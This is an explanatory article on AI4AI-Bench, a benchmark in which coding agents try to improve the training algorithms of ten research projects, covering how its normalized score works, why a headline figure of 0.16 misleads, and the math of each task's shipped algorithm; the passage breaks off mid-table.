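# AI4AI-Bench: a test of whether AI agents can design better training algorithms

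## What AI4AI-Bench asks and what the figure of 0.16 means

AI4AI-Bench tests whether an AI agent can change a training algorithm, the procedure that turns data into a working AI model, so that it produces a better model. Navers Lab, the research arm of the company Einsia AI, published the test with Tsinghua University in August 2026. The agent gets the code of a real research project, one Nvidia B300 graphics processor and four hours. Its version of the code then runs from scratch for up to twelve hours without further input from the agent. A fixed evaluator compares the resulting model with the one that the project's original code produces under the same conditions.

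There are ten such projects. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 combinations of model and settings on each of them, and the average score was 0.166 on a scale from 0 to 1. The headline of a Chinese launch article wrongly suggested that 0.16 might be the strongest AI's score. The number is also easy to misread because of where the scale puts "no improvement".

### Tuning an algorithm and designing one

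A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, its weights. The smallest language model in AI4AI-Bench has about a billion of them. Training means adjusting the weights. A program feeds the model some data, computes a single number for how badly the model did (the loss), works out which way each weight would have to move for the loss to fall, and moves all of them a small step. Then it does this again, thousands of times or more. The recipe for the step is the update rule, and in its simplest form it reads:

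new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss

The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, which is why the formula has a minus sign. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. It is a hyperparameter, meaning a setting chosen outside the algorithm. The batch size, which is the number of examples used in each step, is another. Because a model can get worse late in a run, the program also saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Which checkpoint to keep is also a choice.

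When they can, people usually fine-tune a model that has already been trained, training it further on narrower material, rather than start from random weights. Several tasks in AI4AI-Bench work this way. Some use reinforcement learning, in which the model has no worked answers to copy. It makes attempts, a scoring procedure rewards the good ones, and the update makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. One task uses reinforcement learning to train a small language model to solve Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse.

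Now suppose that a model gets better at its new task during fine-tuning and worse at everything else. An engineer might halve the learning rate, say from 0.00002 to 0.00001. Smaller steps may do less damage, and the algorithm is exactly what it was before. This is tuning. Or the engineer might change the loss. Where the program used to minimize L, it now minimizes L + λD, where D measures how far the model's answers have drifted from those of the model it started as. Every step is now a compromise between learning the new task and keeping the old behaviour, so the same data teaches the model something different. This is designing, if on a small scale. (λ, the weight on the new term, is of course one more hyperparameter for somebody to tune.)

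Chi and colleagues make the same distinction. They count an edit as algorithmic if it rewrites the algorithm, for instance the loss or the update rule, regardless of the edit's size. Reorganizing a thousand lines of code doesn't count if the training procedure stays the same.

The line is less clear in borderline cases than the example suggests. Chi and colleagues count schedules, which are plans for varying a setting over the course of a run, as algorithm design, but they count an edit to the learning rate itself as tuning. When they classify the agents' submissions, they also count a change of training data as a change to how the model learns, although elsewhere they treat data as separate from algorithms. Counting data changes this way can't affect the results much, because only 21 of the 263 submissions with a classifiable change touched the data, and some of those presumably changed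 the loss or the update rule as well.

The benchmark is meant to test a skill closer to diagnosis than to coding. Chi and colleagues describe a machine learning scientist as someone who watches how a run behaves (where the loss spikes, how large the gradients are) and infers which part of the algorithm is at fault. In reinforcement learning, one thing to watch is entropy, roughly how varied the model's choices still are. If entropy has collapsed, the model makes nearly the same attempt every time, so there is almost no difference between attempts to reward. Training for longer is unlikely to help much, but adding a term to the loss that favours variety might. Chi and colleagues' other examples are a penalty term that has grown until it outweighs the main objective, and a reward model (a model that scores answers) that has learned all it can from the easy half of its examples.

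AI4AI-Bench tests coding agents. A language model only produces text, so to act it needs a harness, which is software that repeatedly runs the commands in the model's text and returns the results so the model can choose the next command. The study used two harnesses, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Most of the models also ran at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning a model does before and between actions. The study tested 29 configurations, each combining one model, one harness and one effort level.

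### Why test algorithm design

The motive behind the benchmark is recursive self-improvement. Live Science, in *Could AI ever build itself?*, describes this as the idea that future AI models could direct their own training and development, using the lessons of each round to guide the next. But Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that the idea of AIs generating better and better AIs by themselves is "nonsense", partly because such a system would also have to improve its hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world.

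Chi and colleagues distinguish three levels at which a coding agent could improve the making of AI.

- **Systems engineering** makes the same computation run faster. The work includes writing better kernels (the small programs that do the arithmetic on a graphics processor), splitting a job over many processors, and speeding up the traffic between them.
- **Data** work changes what the model learns from: the mixture of sources, the filtering, the writing of synthetic examples.
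- **Algorithm design** changes how the model learns, through the loss, the update rule and the like.

AI4AI-Bench argues for testing algorithm design because improvements to the other two, kernels and data, run into limits. A kernel that already uses a chip's full computing power or memory bandwidth can't get any faster on that chip. Data is limited because the stock of human text is finite, synthetic text largely repeats what the model already contains, and each further halving of the remaining gap in the loss takes several times as much text as the previous one.

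Chi and colleagues argue that a better algorithm gets more capability from the same computing power. If a new update rule reaches the same loss with 20% less computation, every later training run that uses the rule benefits from that saving, including the one that produces the next agent. Their examples are all methods that have been widely reused. Adam is an update rule that adapts the step size for each weight separately. Layer normalization keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, and GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a form of reinforcement learning that scores each attempt against other attempts at the same problem. They write that if self-improvement is going to compound, most of the compounding has to come from better algorithms.

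AI4AI-Bench can't directly show whether gains of this kind accumulate, because it tests a single round. An agent improves the training of another, usually much smaller model, and nobody then uses the improved model for the next round. But the benchmark can check a precondition. If agents can't find better training algorithms even once, when they have the code and can test ideas with little compute, there are no gains to accumulate. Chi and colleagues also built the test because, they say, agents could do well on earlier ones by collecting data or tuning hyperparameters, and the scores didn't distinguish this from designing a better algorithm.

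### Who made it

The paper is dated 21 August 2026 and has ten authors. Yizhe Chi led the project, and Qinhuai Na is the corresponding author. The team released the ten tasks, the evaluators and every scored submission, so anyone with the hardware can repeat the measurement on newer models or read what a particular agent changed in the code.

Einsia AI is a Singapore company whose main product, a Chrome extension for writing papers, has little to do with training algorithms. The extension works inside Overleaf, a website where researchers write papers in the typesetting language LaTeX. It makes tables and figures, handles citations and polishes text. The founder signs the home page as "Calvin X" and is presumably Calvin Xiao, one of the paper's ten authors.

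Navers Lab is the part of Einsia AI that builds tests and environments for agents. Einsia AI's *Frontier-Engineering Bench* (2026), an earlier Navers Lab project from April, has agents improve solutions to 47 engineering problems, such as how to charge a battery quickly without overheating it or wearing it out. In November Einsia AI (2026) released RoboUniverse-10K, a set of 10,807 simulated environments for training robot-controlling agents, which it developed with researchers from Tsinghua and five other universities. A week later it released InsightPro, which Einsia AI's *Can an Entire Research Field Fit into One Context Window?* (2026) describes as an open-source store of structured knowledge for AI agents.

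Einsia entered no model of its own in AI4AI-Bench, so it has no obvious stake in which model comes first, though it may well have a stake in people using the benchmark. Chi and colleagues note that a test like this is also a natural environment for training agents by reinforcement learning, and they designed the scoring partly for that use. The company already uses its environments for training. Einsia AI reports that a model's success rate on held-out robot tasks rose from 0.8% to 21.2% after fine-tuning on about 17,000 recorded interactions from RoboUniverse-10K.

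### Where 0.16 comes from

The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Synced in English) published the launch article, *最强AI改进自己仅得0.16分?* (2026), the day after the date on the paper. The title translates roughly as "The strongest AI scores only 0.16 at improving itself?" According to 机器之心, the announcement on X drew 1.1 million views in seven hours.

The question mark is almost the only hedge in the headline. Further down, 机器之心 describes the scale correctly and names Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, as the strongest overall, but gives no score for that model. The article prints several averages: 0.126 and 0.226 for two groups of submissions, 0.094 and 0.196 for the lowest and highest reasoning effort, and 0.204 for the highest effort in Codex alone. None of them is 0.16, and nothing in the discussion of the results explains that number, so readers can't check the headline against the article.

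The paper has the figures that settle it:

| Average over | Score |
|---|---|
| All 290 attempts (29 configurations, ten tasks each) | 0.166 |
| Claude Opus 5, all five levels of reasoning effort | 0.250 |
| Claude Opus 5 at medium effort, the best configuration | 0.288 |
| For comparison: the original algorithms | 0.1 |

The figure of 0.16 is almost certainly the average of the whole study with the last digit cut off, since rounding would have given 0.17. That average includes the weakest models at their lowest settings and 19 attempts that scored zero because they produced no usable model. The strongest AI in the study scored about one and a half times the headline figure, and the best single configuration scored nearly twice as much.

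The Chinese headline gives 0.16 as a score, but that is the score of the average attempt. A more charitable reading, though it probably rests on a coincidence, is that 0.16 measures how far the strongest AI got from the existing algorithm to perfection. Claude Opus 5's score of 0.250 is 0.15 above that of the original algorithms, which are 0.9 below the top of the scale. Dividing 0.15 by 0.9 gives 0.167, so a headline saying that the strongest AI got about a sixth of the way would have been fair.

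The score of 0.16 out of 1 is also easy to misread, because an agent that returned the code unchanged would get about 0.1, the score assigned to the project's existing algorithm. A score of 0 means that the model learned nothing useful about the task, or that there was no model at all. The average attempt scored 0.066 above the existing algorithm, which is about 7% of the distance from 0.1 to 1. The best configuration covered about a fifth of that distance.

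These gains are small, but the top of the scale is very hard to reach. A score of 1 means the best value the measurement allows, whether or not any model could achieve it. In one task, the original code trains a model with 1.5 billion weights to write programs, and about 13% of that model's attempts at a set of 175 problems pass all the tests. A score of 1 would require every attempt at every problem to pass. Nobody expects that of such a small model, so a low score on this task is weaker evidence of a poor agent than it seems.

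The description "strongest" also became outdated quickly. The newest models in the August study were Kimi K3 and models from the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 families, but by late November Einsia AI was running its robot benchmark on GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The results of 0.250 and 0.288 therefore describe the models of summer 2026.

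## The ten training algorithms the agents were given

The shipped algorithm is the training method in each of the ten project repositories before the agent edits it. The baseline is the score of the model this method produces, which the agent has to beat. Chi and colleagues chose the ten so that each represents a different family of algorithms. Each repository had to contain an algorithm that its authors really run, rather than a tutorial or toy example, and include a fixed model to start from. A single B300 GPU also had to be able to reproduce the final metric, the measurement that decides the result, within half a day.

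| Task | What the shipped algorithm does | Starting model | Final metric | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenR1 | Imitates worked solutions | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct | LiveCodeBench | 0.127 |
| OPD | Imitates a teacher model | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | AIME 2024 and 2025 | 0.436 |
| BTRM | Learns to score answers | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | RewardBench | 74.9 |
| DPO | Learns to write preferred answers | Zephyr/Mistral-7B merge | IFEval | 0.424 |
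| RAGEN | Learns a puzzle by trial and error | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Sokoban boards solved | 0.170 |
| DDPO | Learns to make prettier pictures | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | Aesthetic score | 5.84 |
| NPO | Removes knowledge from a model | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Balanced score | 0.887 |
| DiGress | Learns to generate molecules | QM9 graph diffusion model | Test negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 65.8 |
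| Model Soup | Averages the weights of many models | 72 CLIP ViT-B/32 checkpoints | ImageNet-V2 accuracy | 0.686 |
| OWL | Deletes 70% of a model's weights | OPT-6.7B | WikiText-2 perplexity (lower is better) | 53.4 |

A figure such as 1.5B in a name is the model's size in billions of weights.

### Learning from examples

OpenR1 is the plainest of the ten tasks. Its shipped algorithm is supervised fine-tuning, which means that the model practises reproducing good answers. The model is a small one for programming, from Alibaba's Qwen family, and the data are 8,005 Python examples from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every position it gives a probability to each token that could come next. The loss is low when the tokens of the real solution got high probabilities:

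loss = −(1/N) Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the problem, yₜ is token number t of the solution, and N is the solution's length in tokens. π(a | b) is the probability the model gives to a after reading b. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one that it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. This is the cross-entropy loss, and most of the other tasks use it somewhere. The program masks the problem statement, leaving its tokens out of the sum, because the model only needs to get better at writing solutions.

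The baseline pass rate is about 13%. The 175 problems come from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and the trained model writes ten programs for each. The evaluator cuts each answer off after 2,048 tokens, so a model that learned to reason at length before writing any code would often reach the limit before finishing its program.

An agent could change the loss to give more weight to the tokens that the model gets wrong, since much of a program is routine text that the starting model already predicts almost perfectly. This would be a learning-side change because it edits how the model learns. A second pass over the same 8,005 examples would instead be a run-side change, an edit to how the training is run.

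A model trained to imitate finished solutions always continues from correct text during training, but in use it has to continue from its own text, mistakes included. On-policy distillation (OPD) avoids this mismatch. Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher, and "on-policy" means that the student writes the text it trains on.

The student in OPD is a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights. It writes an attempt at a problem, and the program then looks up how probable the teacher would have found each token. In its usual form, on-policy distillation minimizes the average, over text that the student wrote, of

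log π_student(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log π_teacher(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

If the student gave a token a high probability and the teacher gave it a very low one, this difference is large, and training makes the token less likely. If the two models assign the same probabilities everywhere, the average is zero and the student has nothing left to learn. The student gets a correction at every token, whereas a reward for the right final answer would give it one number for thousands of tokens.

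Chi and colleagues describe the shipped version as sampled-token distillation, which presumably means that it makes this comparison only for the token the student actually wrote. This takes little compute but gives a noisy signal. An agent could change the learning side by comparing the two models on every token the student might have written at that point, or on the hundred most likely.

The final metric is the share of correct answers on AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. The student model makes 32 attempts at each of the 60 questions from 2024 and 2025, with up to 31,744 tokens per attempt. It scores 43.6% when trained with the shipped algorithm. Because there are only 60 questions, one that goes from never solved to always solved raises the result by 1.7 percentage points.

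### Learning from preferences

For many requests, nobody can write down the one right answer, but people or other models can pick the better of two answers. BTRM uses such comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Training starts from a 7-billion-weight model from the French company Mistral, and the comparisons come from a public collection called UltraFeedback.

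The shipped algorithm turns comparisons into a loss with the Bradley–Terry model, the BT in the task's name. It is a statistical model of contests between pairs, and chess ratings rest on much the same idea. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out, each answer has a hidden score r, and the probability that a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

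P(1 beats 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. The reward model should make the judgments in the data as probable as possible, so the loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(r_better − r_worse)

The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.007 when the better answer leads by 5, so a pair that the model already ranks correctly with a large lead has almost no further influence on the weights. An agent could change that by subtracting a margin m from the lead before applying σ. Training would then keep widening the gap on pairs that the model already ranks correctly, and m could be larger where one answer is much better than the other.

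RewardBench, the test for this task, contains 2,985 pairs of answers. Guessing would score 50 and a perfect ranking 100, so the baseline of 74.9 is about halfway between the two. If any training example overlaps with RewardBench, the run is void.

A reward model is usually built to train a language model. The older procedure does this with reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The fourth task is DPO, a simple loss that Rafailov and colleagues showed can replace both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning.

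Their derivation starts from the best possible outcome of the older procedure, which has a known form. The ideal model gives each answer y the probability

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. But the equation can also run backwards, from the model to the reward that would make this model ideal:

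r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The Z term is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains is the Bradley–Terry loss again, now written in probabilities that the language model can supply itself:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)] )

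In this formula, y_w is the better answer (the winner) and y_l is the worse one. Training gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

The loss depends only on how likely the better answer is relative to the worse one. It falls by the same amount if the better answer becomes twice as likely while the worse one stays the same, or if the better answer becomes half as likely and the worse one a quarter as likely. In the second case, the model has moved away from both answers and towards answers that nobody rated. Adding the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the better answer, a learning-side change, would discourage this.

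The final metric for DPO is IFEval, a set of prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. Under the strict rule used here, a prompt counts as correct only if the response follows every instruction in it. The shipped algorithm reaches 42.4% on 413 prompts. Nothing in the loss refers to word counts or formats, so training improves the score only to the extent that the preferred answers also follow instructions better than the rejected ones. An agent that noticed this could gain a lot by bringing the training signal closer to the test.

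### Learning from rewards

RAGEN and DDPO use reinforcement learning. RAGEN trains a 3-billion-weight Qwen model to play Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. Wang, Wang and colleagues built the original system (*RAGEN*, 2025) to study how language models learn tasks that take several turns. The model reads the state of the board, writes its reasoning and a few moves, then reads the new state and continues. In their experiments it had at most five turns and ten moves. Sokoban is a good test of planning because many mistakes, such as pushing a box into a corner, can't be undone.

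The shipped algorithm is GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a variant of an older algorithm called PPO. PPO trains a second model, the critic, to estimate how well an attempt is going. GRPO saves memory by comparing attempts at the same problem instead:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R₁ … R_G) / (standard deviation of R₁ … R_G)

Rᵢ is the reward of attempt i, Aᵢ is its advantage, and G is the number of attempts. A positive advantage makes every token of the attempt more likely, and a negative one makes them all less likely.

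Suppose that an attempt earns 1 if it solves the board and 0 if it doesn't. (The real rewards are a little finer. Wang and colleagues subtracted 0.1 for a badly formatted response, for instance.) They used groups of 16 attempts. If 2 of the 16 succeed, the mean is 2/16 = 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) = 0.331. Each success then has an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.331 = 2.65, and each failure has (0 − 0.125)/0.331 = −0.38. Other groups work out as follows:

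| Successes out of 16 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 2 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A rare success or a rare failure changes the model's weights a lot. When all attempts in a group have the same result, the model learns nothing from that group, because the formula divides zero by zero and programs treat the result as zero. This matters for Sokoban because the starting model solves only 60 of the 512 test boards, or 11.7%. If all boards were equally hard, about 14% of groups of 16 would contain no success. The real share is probably higher because some boards are harder than others.

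The update also has a brake. For each token, the program computes the ratio ρ between its probability now and its probability when the model wrote the attempt, and then maximizes the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, once a token from a successful attempt is 20% more likely than before, making it even more likely doesn't increase the objective. Without such a limit, a few lucky attempts could change the model drastically. However, the formula gives every move in an attempt the same advantage. If the model makes six aimless moves and then solves the board, those six get the same positive advantage as the moves that solved it.

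Wang and colleagues, who mostly trained a smaller model with half a billion weights, found that training on Sokoban improved performance at first, but performance then collapsed. They found the reason in a simpler task, where the model reasoned in varied ways early on but later repeated a few fixed phrases that had once earned a reward. They call this the Echo Trap. A shrinking spread of rewards was often an early sign. One remedy was to train only on the starting positions with the most varied outcomes, by default the top quarter.

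PPO collapsed later than GRPO on Sokoban and reached higher performance. One obvious learning-side change for an agent is therefore to restore the critic, so that individual moves can be credited or blamed.

The shipped algorithm raises the number of solved boards from 60 to 87 out of 512, which gives a baseline of 0.170. This is a weak result, and the run took only 46 minutes, while a rerun may last up to twelve hours.

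DDPO applies reinforcement learning to image generation. The model in this task, Stable Diffusion, is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until an image appears. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) treats each step as an action: the model takes the prompt and the current noisy image and produces a slightly cleaner image. Only the finished image earns a reward.

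They have a technical reason for splitting the process up. Reinforcement learning needs the probability of whatever the model did, and nobody can compute the exact probability that a diffusion model produces a given picture. But each single step is a draw from a normal distribution, for which the probability has a simple formula. So the gradient is an average, over many generated pictures, of

Σₜ ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) × r(x₀, c)

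where c is the prompt, xₜ is the image with t steps still to go, x₀ is the finished picture and r is its reward. The term ∇ log p is the direction in which the weights must move to make a step more likely. Steps that led to a picture with a high reward get a strong push in that direction. The shipped program applies all this to an adapter, a small set of additional weights, and leaves the original model as it is.

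The reward comes from a model that predicts how people would rate an image's aesthetics. Black and colleagues used a linear formula on top of CLIP, a model that turns images into lists of numbers. Its makers fitted the formula to 176,000 human ratings between 1 and 10. In AI4AI-Bench, the final metric is the average aesthetic score of 256 pictures, and the baseline is 5.84. Training therefore optimizes the same score that the final test measures, unlike in the DPO task.

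DDPO treats the reward as a black box that takes in a picture and returns a number. But the aesthetic predictor is a neural network, so an agent could compute how to change each pixel to raise the score, and pass that information back through the denoising steps to the weights. This learning-side change would replace trial and error with direct calculation. It would also make the predictor's flaws easier to exploit, producing pictures that score well without looking good. The evaluator records whether the pictures still match their prompts and differ from one another, but only the aesthetic score counts towards the result.

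### Removing knowledge

NPO is the only task in which the model has to get worse at something. The aim is machine unlearning, which means making a model behave as if it had never seen certain data, such as private or copyrighted material. Retraining the model without that data would be the cleanest solution, but it usually costs too much.

The task uses TOFU, a set of biographies of 200 invented authors. A model that has learned all 200 must forget 20 of them (10%) and keep the rest. Because the authors don't exist, the model can't have learned about them from any other source.

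The simplest method is gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse by changing the weights to raise the loss on the unwanted text. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that it soon ruins the whole model, which ends up writing gibberish. The cross-entropy loss has no upper limit, so training can keep raising it, and text the model has already forgotten still changes the weights at full strength.

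Their alternative, which is the shipped algorithm, takes the DPO loss and drops the better answer. The text to forget plays the part of the worse one:

loss = (2/β) × log( 1 + [π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)]^β )

The gradient of this loss points in the same direction as gradient ascent, but for each text it carries an additional factor

w = 2q/(1 + q), where q = [π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)]^β

At the start the model equals the reference model, so q and w are both 1 and the method is identical to gradient ascent. With β = 0.1, w falls to 0.67 when an answer has become a thousand times less likely than at the start, and to 0.02 when it has become 10²⁰ times less likely. By then the answer hardly influences the model's weights. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a 50-token answer becomes about 10²⁰ times less likely if each token becomes only two and a half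 times less likely.

Zhang and colleagues got their best results by combining this with an ordinary cross-entropy loss on the authors to keep. Another learning-side change would be to penalize differences between the new and old models' predictions on those authors. The old model's probabilities for all possible tokens contain more information than the one correct answer, so matching them may protect the surrounding knowledge better.

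The balanced score combines two measurements. Extraction strength, which should be low, is roughly how easily the model can still be made to complete a memorized text. Model utility, which should be high, covers what the model should still know. The evaluator rescales both, using the model before unlearning and a model that learned only the other 180 authors as reference points, and takes the harmonic mean of the results. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower value, so an agent can't score well by making the model forget everything. If one value is 1 and the other 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.18, while the ordinary average would be 0.55.

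### Generating molecules

DiGress is also a diffusion model, but it generates graphs, which are sets of points with links between them. A molecule is a graph whose points are atoms and whose links are chemical bonds. The kind of noise that works for pictures suits graphs poorly because it adds a small random amount to every number, while a bond has to be one of a few distinct types, such as single or double.

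Vignac, Krawczuk and colleagues (2022), in *DiGress*, therefore use noise that changes types. At each step, every atom may turn into another element and every bond into another kind of bond. "No bond" counts as a kind too. A table of probabilities governs the changes, and in the version that they recommend it has a simple meaning: an atom either keeps its type or gets a new one at random, with common elements more likely than rare ones. After t steps, the probability that an atom has type k is

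ᾱₜ × [1 if k was its original type, otherwise 0] + (1 − ᾱₜ) × [share of type k in the training data]

The number ᾱₜ falls from 1 to almost 0 during the process. This formula lets the program jump straight to any level of noise. Bonds work the same way. Drawing new types according to how common they are matters most for bonds, since most pairs of atoms in a molecule have none. A molecule with nine atoms has 36 pairs, and if every bond type, including no bond, were equally likely, the noise would give it too many bonds to resemble any real molecule.

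The network sees a noisy molecule and has to guess the original. For each atom and each pair of atoms it returns a probability for every type, and the loss adds up the errors:

loss = Σ over atoms (cross-entropy) + λ × Σ over pairs (cross-entropy)

To make a new molecule, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly applies the network's guesses, removing a little noise each time.

The training data are QM9, a standard dataset of small molecules with up to nine non-hydrogen atoms. The final metric is the negative log-likelihood of molecules left out of training, which is lower when the model assigns them higher probability. Vignac and colleagues reported 69.6 ± 1.5 for their original model. The baseline in AI4AI-Bench does better, at 65.8, perhaps because the shipped code trains for longer.

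The loss and the final metric are related but different. The exact likelihood of a molecule is intractable, so the evaluator computes a bound on it that weights the noise levels differently from the provided loss. An agent could train on the bound itself, which would be a learning-side change. Black and colleagues note that with images, objectives closer to the likelihood often lead to worse pictures. If the same holds for molecules, training on the bound might improve the final metric while making the generated molecules worse, because the metric isn't computed from them.

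### Two tasks without training

The last two repositories involve no training. Chi and colleagues kept them because choosing which models to combine or which weights to delete is as much an algorithmic question as choosing a loss function.

Model Soup starts from 72 versions of a CLIP model that classify photographs. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, fine-tuned the same CLIP model 72 times with randomly chosen hyperparameters, and the benchmark's checkpoints are almost certainly theirs. Normally one would keep the best of the 72 and throw the others away. The shipped algorithm instead averages all of them, weight by weight:

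θ_soup = (1/72) × (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ₇₂)

Each θ is the full list of a model's weights. Averaging two neural networks can easily produce a useless one, but all 72 models here started from the same pretrained weights and didn't move far, so averages of their weights are mostly good models too, and sometimes better ones.

Wortsman and colleagues didn't consider the plain average their best method. Their main one is the greedy soup: sort the models by accuracy, then go down the list and keep a model in the average only if accuracy on a separate set of images doesn't fall. Their results with the 72 models were:

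| Method | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Average on five altered test sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Average of all 72 | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Learned weights for each layer | 81.37 | 50.87 |

ImageNet is the standard collection of labelled photographs. The plain average came first across the five altered sets, which test whether a model still works on different kinds of images. AI4AI-Bench bases its final metric on one of these sets, ImageNet-V2, so the supplied average may be harder to beat than its result on the original ImageNet suggests. It classifies 68.6% of the 10,000 photographs in ImageNet-V2 correctly.

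The learned weights in the last row are clearly a learning-side change, because they replace the fixed 1/72 with numbers that a program finds by minimizing a loss. AI4AI-Bench allows negative weights, which subtract a model from the mixture. The greedy soup is harder to classify, because one could also call it a choice of checkpoints, which Chi and colleagues normally count as run-side.

OWL is about pruning, which means setting many of a model's weights to zero so that the model needs less memory or computation. The model is OPT-6.7B, an older language model from Meta, and between 69.9% and 70.1% of the weights in its main part must be zero at the end. The simplest rule deletes the smallest weights. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, explain why this goes wrong. A weight multiplies some input, and in large language models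 a few inputs are about a hundred times larger than the rest. A small weight on a huge input can matter more than a large weight on a tiny one. Their method, Wanda, gives each weight the score

Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| × ‖Xⱼ‖

where Wᵢⱼ is the weight that connects input j to output i, and ‖Xⱼ‖ measures how large input j typically is on some sample text. A weight of 0.1 on an input of size 100 scores 10, and a weight of 2 on an input of size 1 scores 2, so Wanda deletes the second although it is twenty times larger. For each output separately, the program deletes the weights with the lowest scores.

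Sun and colleagues deleted half the weights of LLaMA-7B, another Meta model. Its average accuracy on seven tests fell from 60.0% to 46.9% with the simple rule and to 54.2% with Wanda. Wanda deletes the same share of weights in every layer. OWL, which gives the task its name, varies the share so that layers with more of the unusually important weights keep a larger share of their weights.

The final metric is perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. The baseline of 53.4 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 53 equally likely tokens. Deleting 70% of the weights at once does a lot of damage, and an agent could repair some of it by adjusting the remaining weights to compensate. SparseGPT, an earlier method, already does this. It was barely better than Wanda in the tests with half the weights removed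 (54.9% against 54.2% on LLaMA-7B), but at 70% there is more damage to repair.

### What the selection leaves out

Seven of the ten tasks involve language models, and six of those are fine-tuning tasks. The selection covers much of what AI companies do with a language model once it has its general knowledge. The largest models have about 7 billion weights, and every task runs on one processor. Some techniques that help a small model don't help one a hundred times larger, and AI4AI-Bench can't show which. It also can't test algorithms designed to train well across thousands of processors.

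No task pretrains a language model, the long first stage in which a model with random weights learns from a huge amount of text. The admission rules exclude pretraining because every repository had to come with a starting model. The compute required can't be the only reason, since Chi and colleagues discuss autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which agents improve a five-minute training run of a tiny language model. The omission matters for their argument about self-improvement. They cite four inventions as proof that a better algorithm keeps producing gains. Two of them, DPO and GRPO, are among the algorithms the agents were given, but the other two, Adam and layer normalization, provide much of their benefit in pretraining. An agent may replace the update rule in any task that trains a model, but it would learn only whether the new rule is better for a few hours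 of fine-tuning.

Most of the supplied algorithms are also several years old, and researchers have published improvements to many of them. Some of these improvements, such as the greedy soup, appeared in the same papers as the originals. An agent that remembers the literature can therefore beat some of the baselines without inventing anything.

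## How ten different results become one score

The ten final metrics can't be meaningfully averaged as they are, because most are percentages but the aesthetic score isn't, and in two tasks a lower number is better. AI4AI-Bench therefore converts each result to a normalized score, where 0.1 is the shipped algorithm's result and 1 is the task optimum, the best value the metric allows.

The normalized score distinguishes between large and small improvements over the baseline. One submission raised the accuracy of the averaged image classifier in Model Soup by 1.5 percentage points and scored 0.143. Another cut the perplexity of the pruned language model in OWL from 53.4 to 13.0 and scored 0.42. Counting how often an agent beats the baseline would treat these two results as equal. The normalized score also suits the plan to train agents on the benchmark, since it can separate two attempts that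 both beat the baseline or both fail to.

### The formula

The conversion uses three fixed points for each task. They are the baseline b, the task optimum x\* and the uninformative point x₀, which is the result of a model that has learned nothing about the task. The progress coordinate φ re-expresses the metric so that higher always means better. If the submission's result x is at least as good as the baseline,

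score = 0.1 + 0.9 × [φ(x) − φ(b)] / [φ(x\*) − φ(b)]

and if it is worse,

score = 0.1 × [φ(x) − φ(x₀)] / [φ(b) − φ(x₀)]

The first fraction is the share of the gap between the baseline and the optimum that the submission closes. The second is the share of the baseline's lead over a useless model that the submission keeps. Both formulas give 0.1 when x equals b.

| Task | Uninformative point x₀ | Baseline b | Optimum x\* | φ(x) |
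|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenR1, RAGEN, OPD, DPO, Model Soup | 0 | 0.127 to 0.686 | 1 | x |
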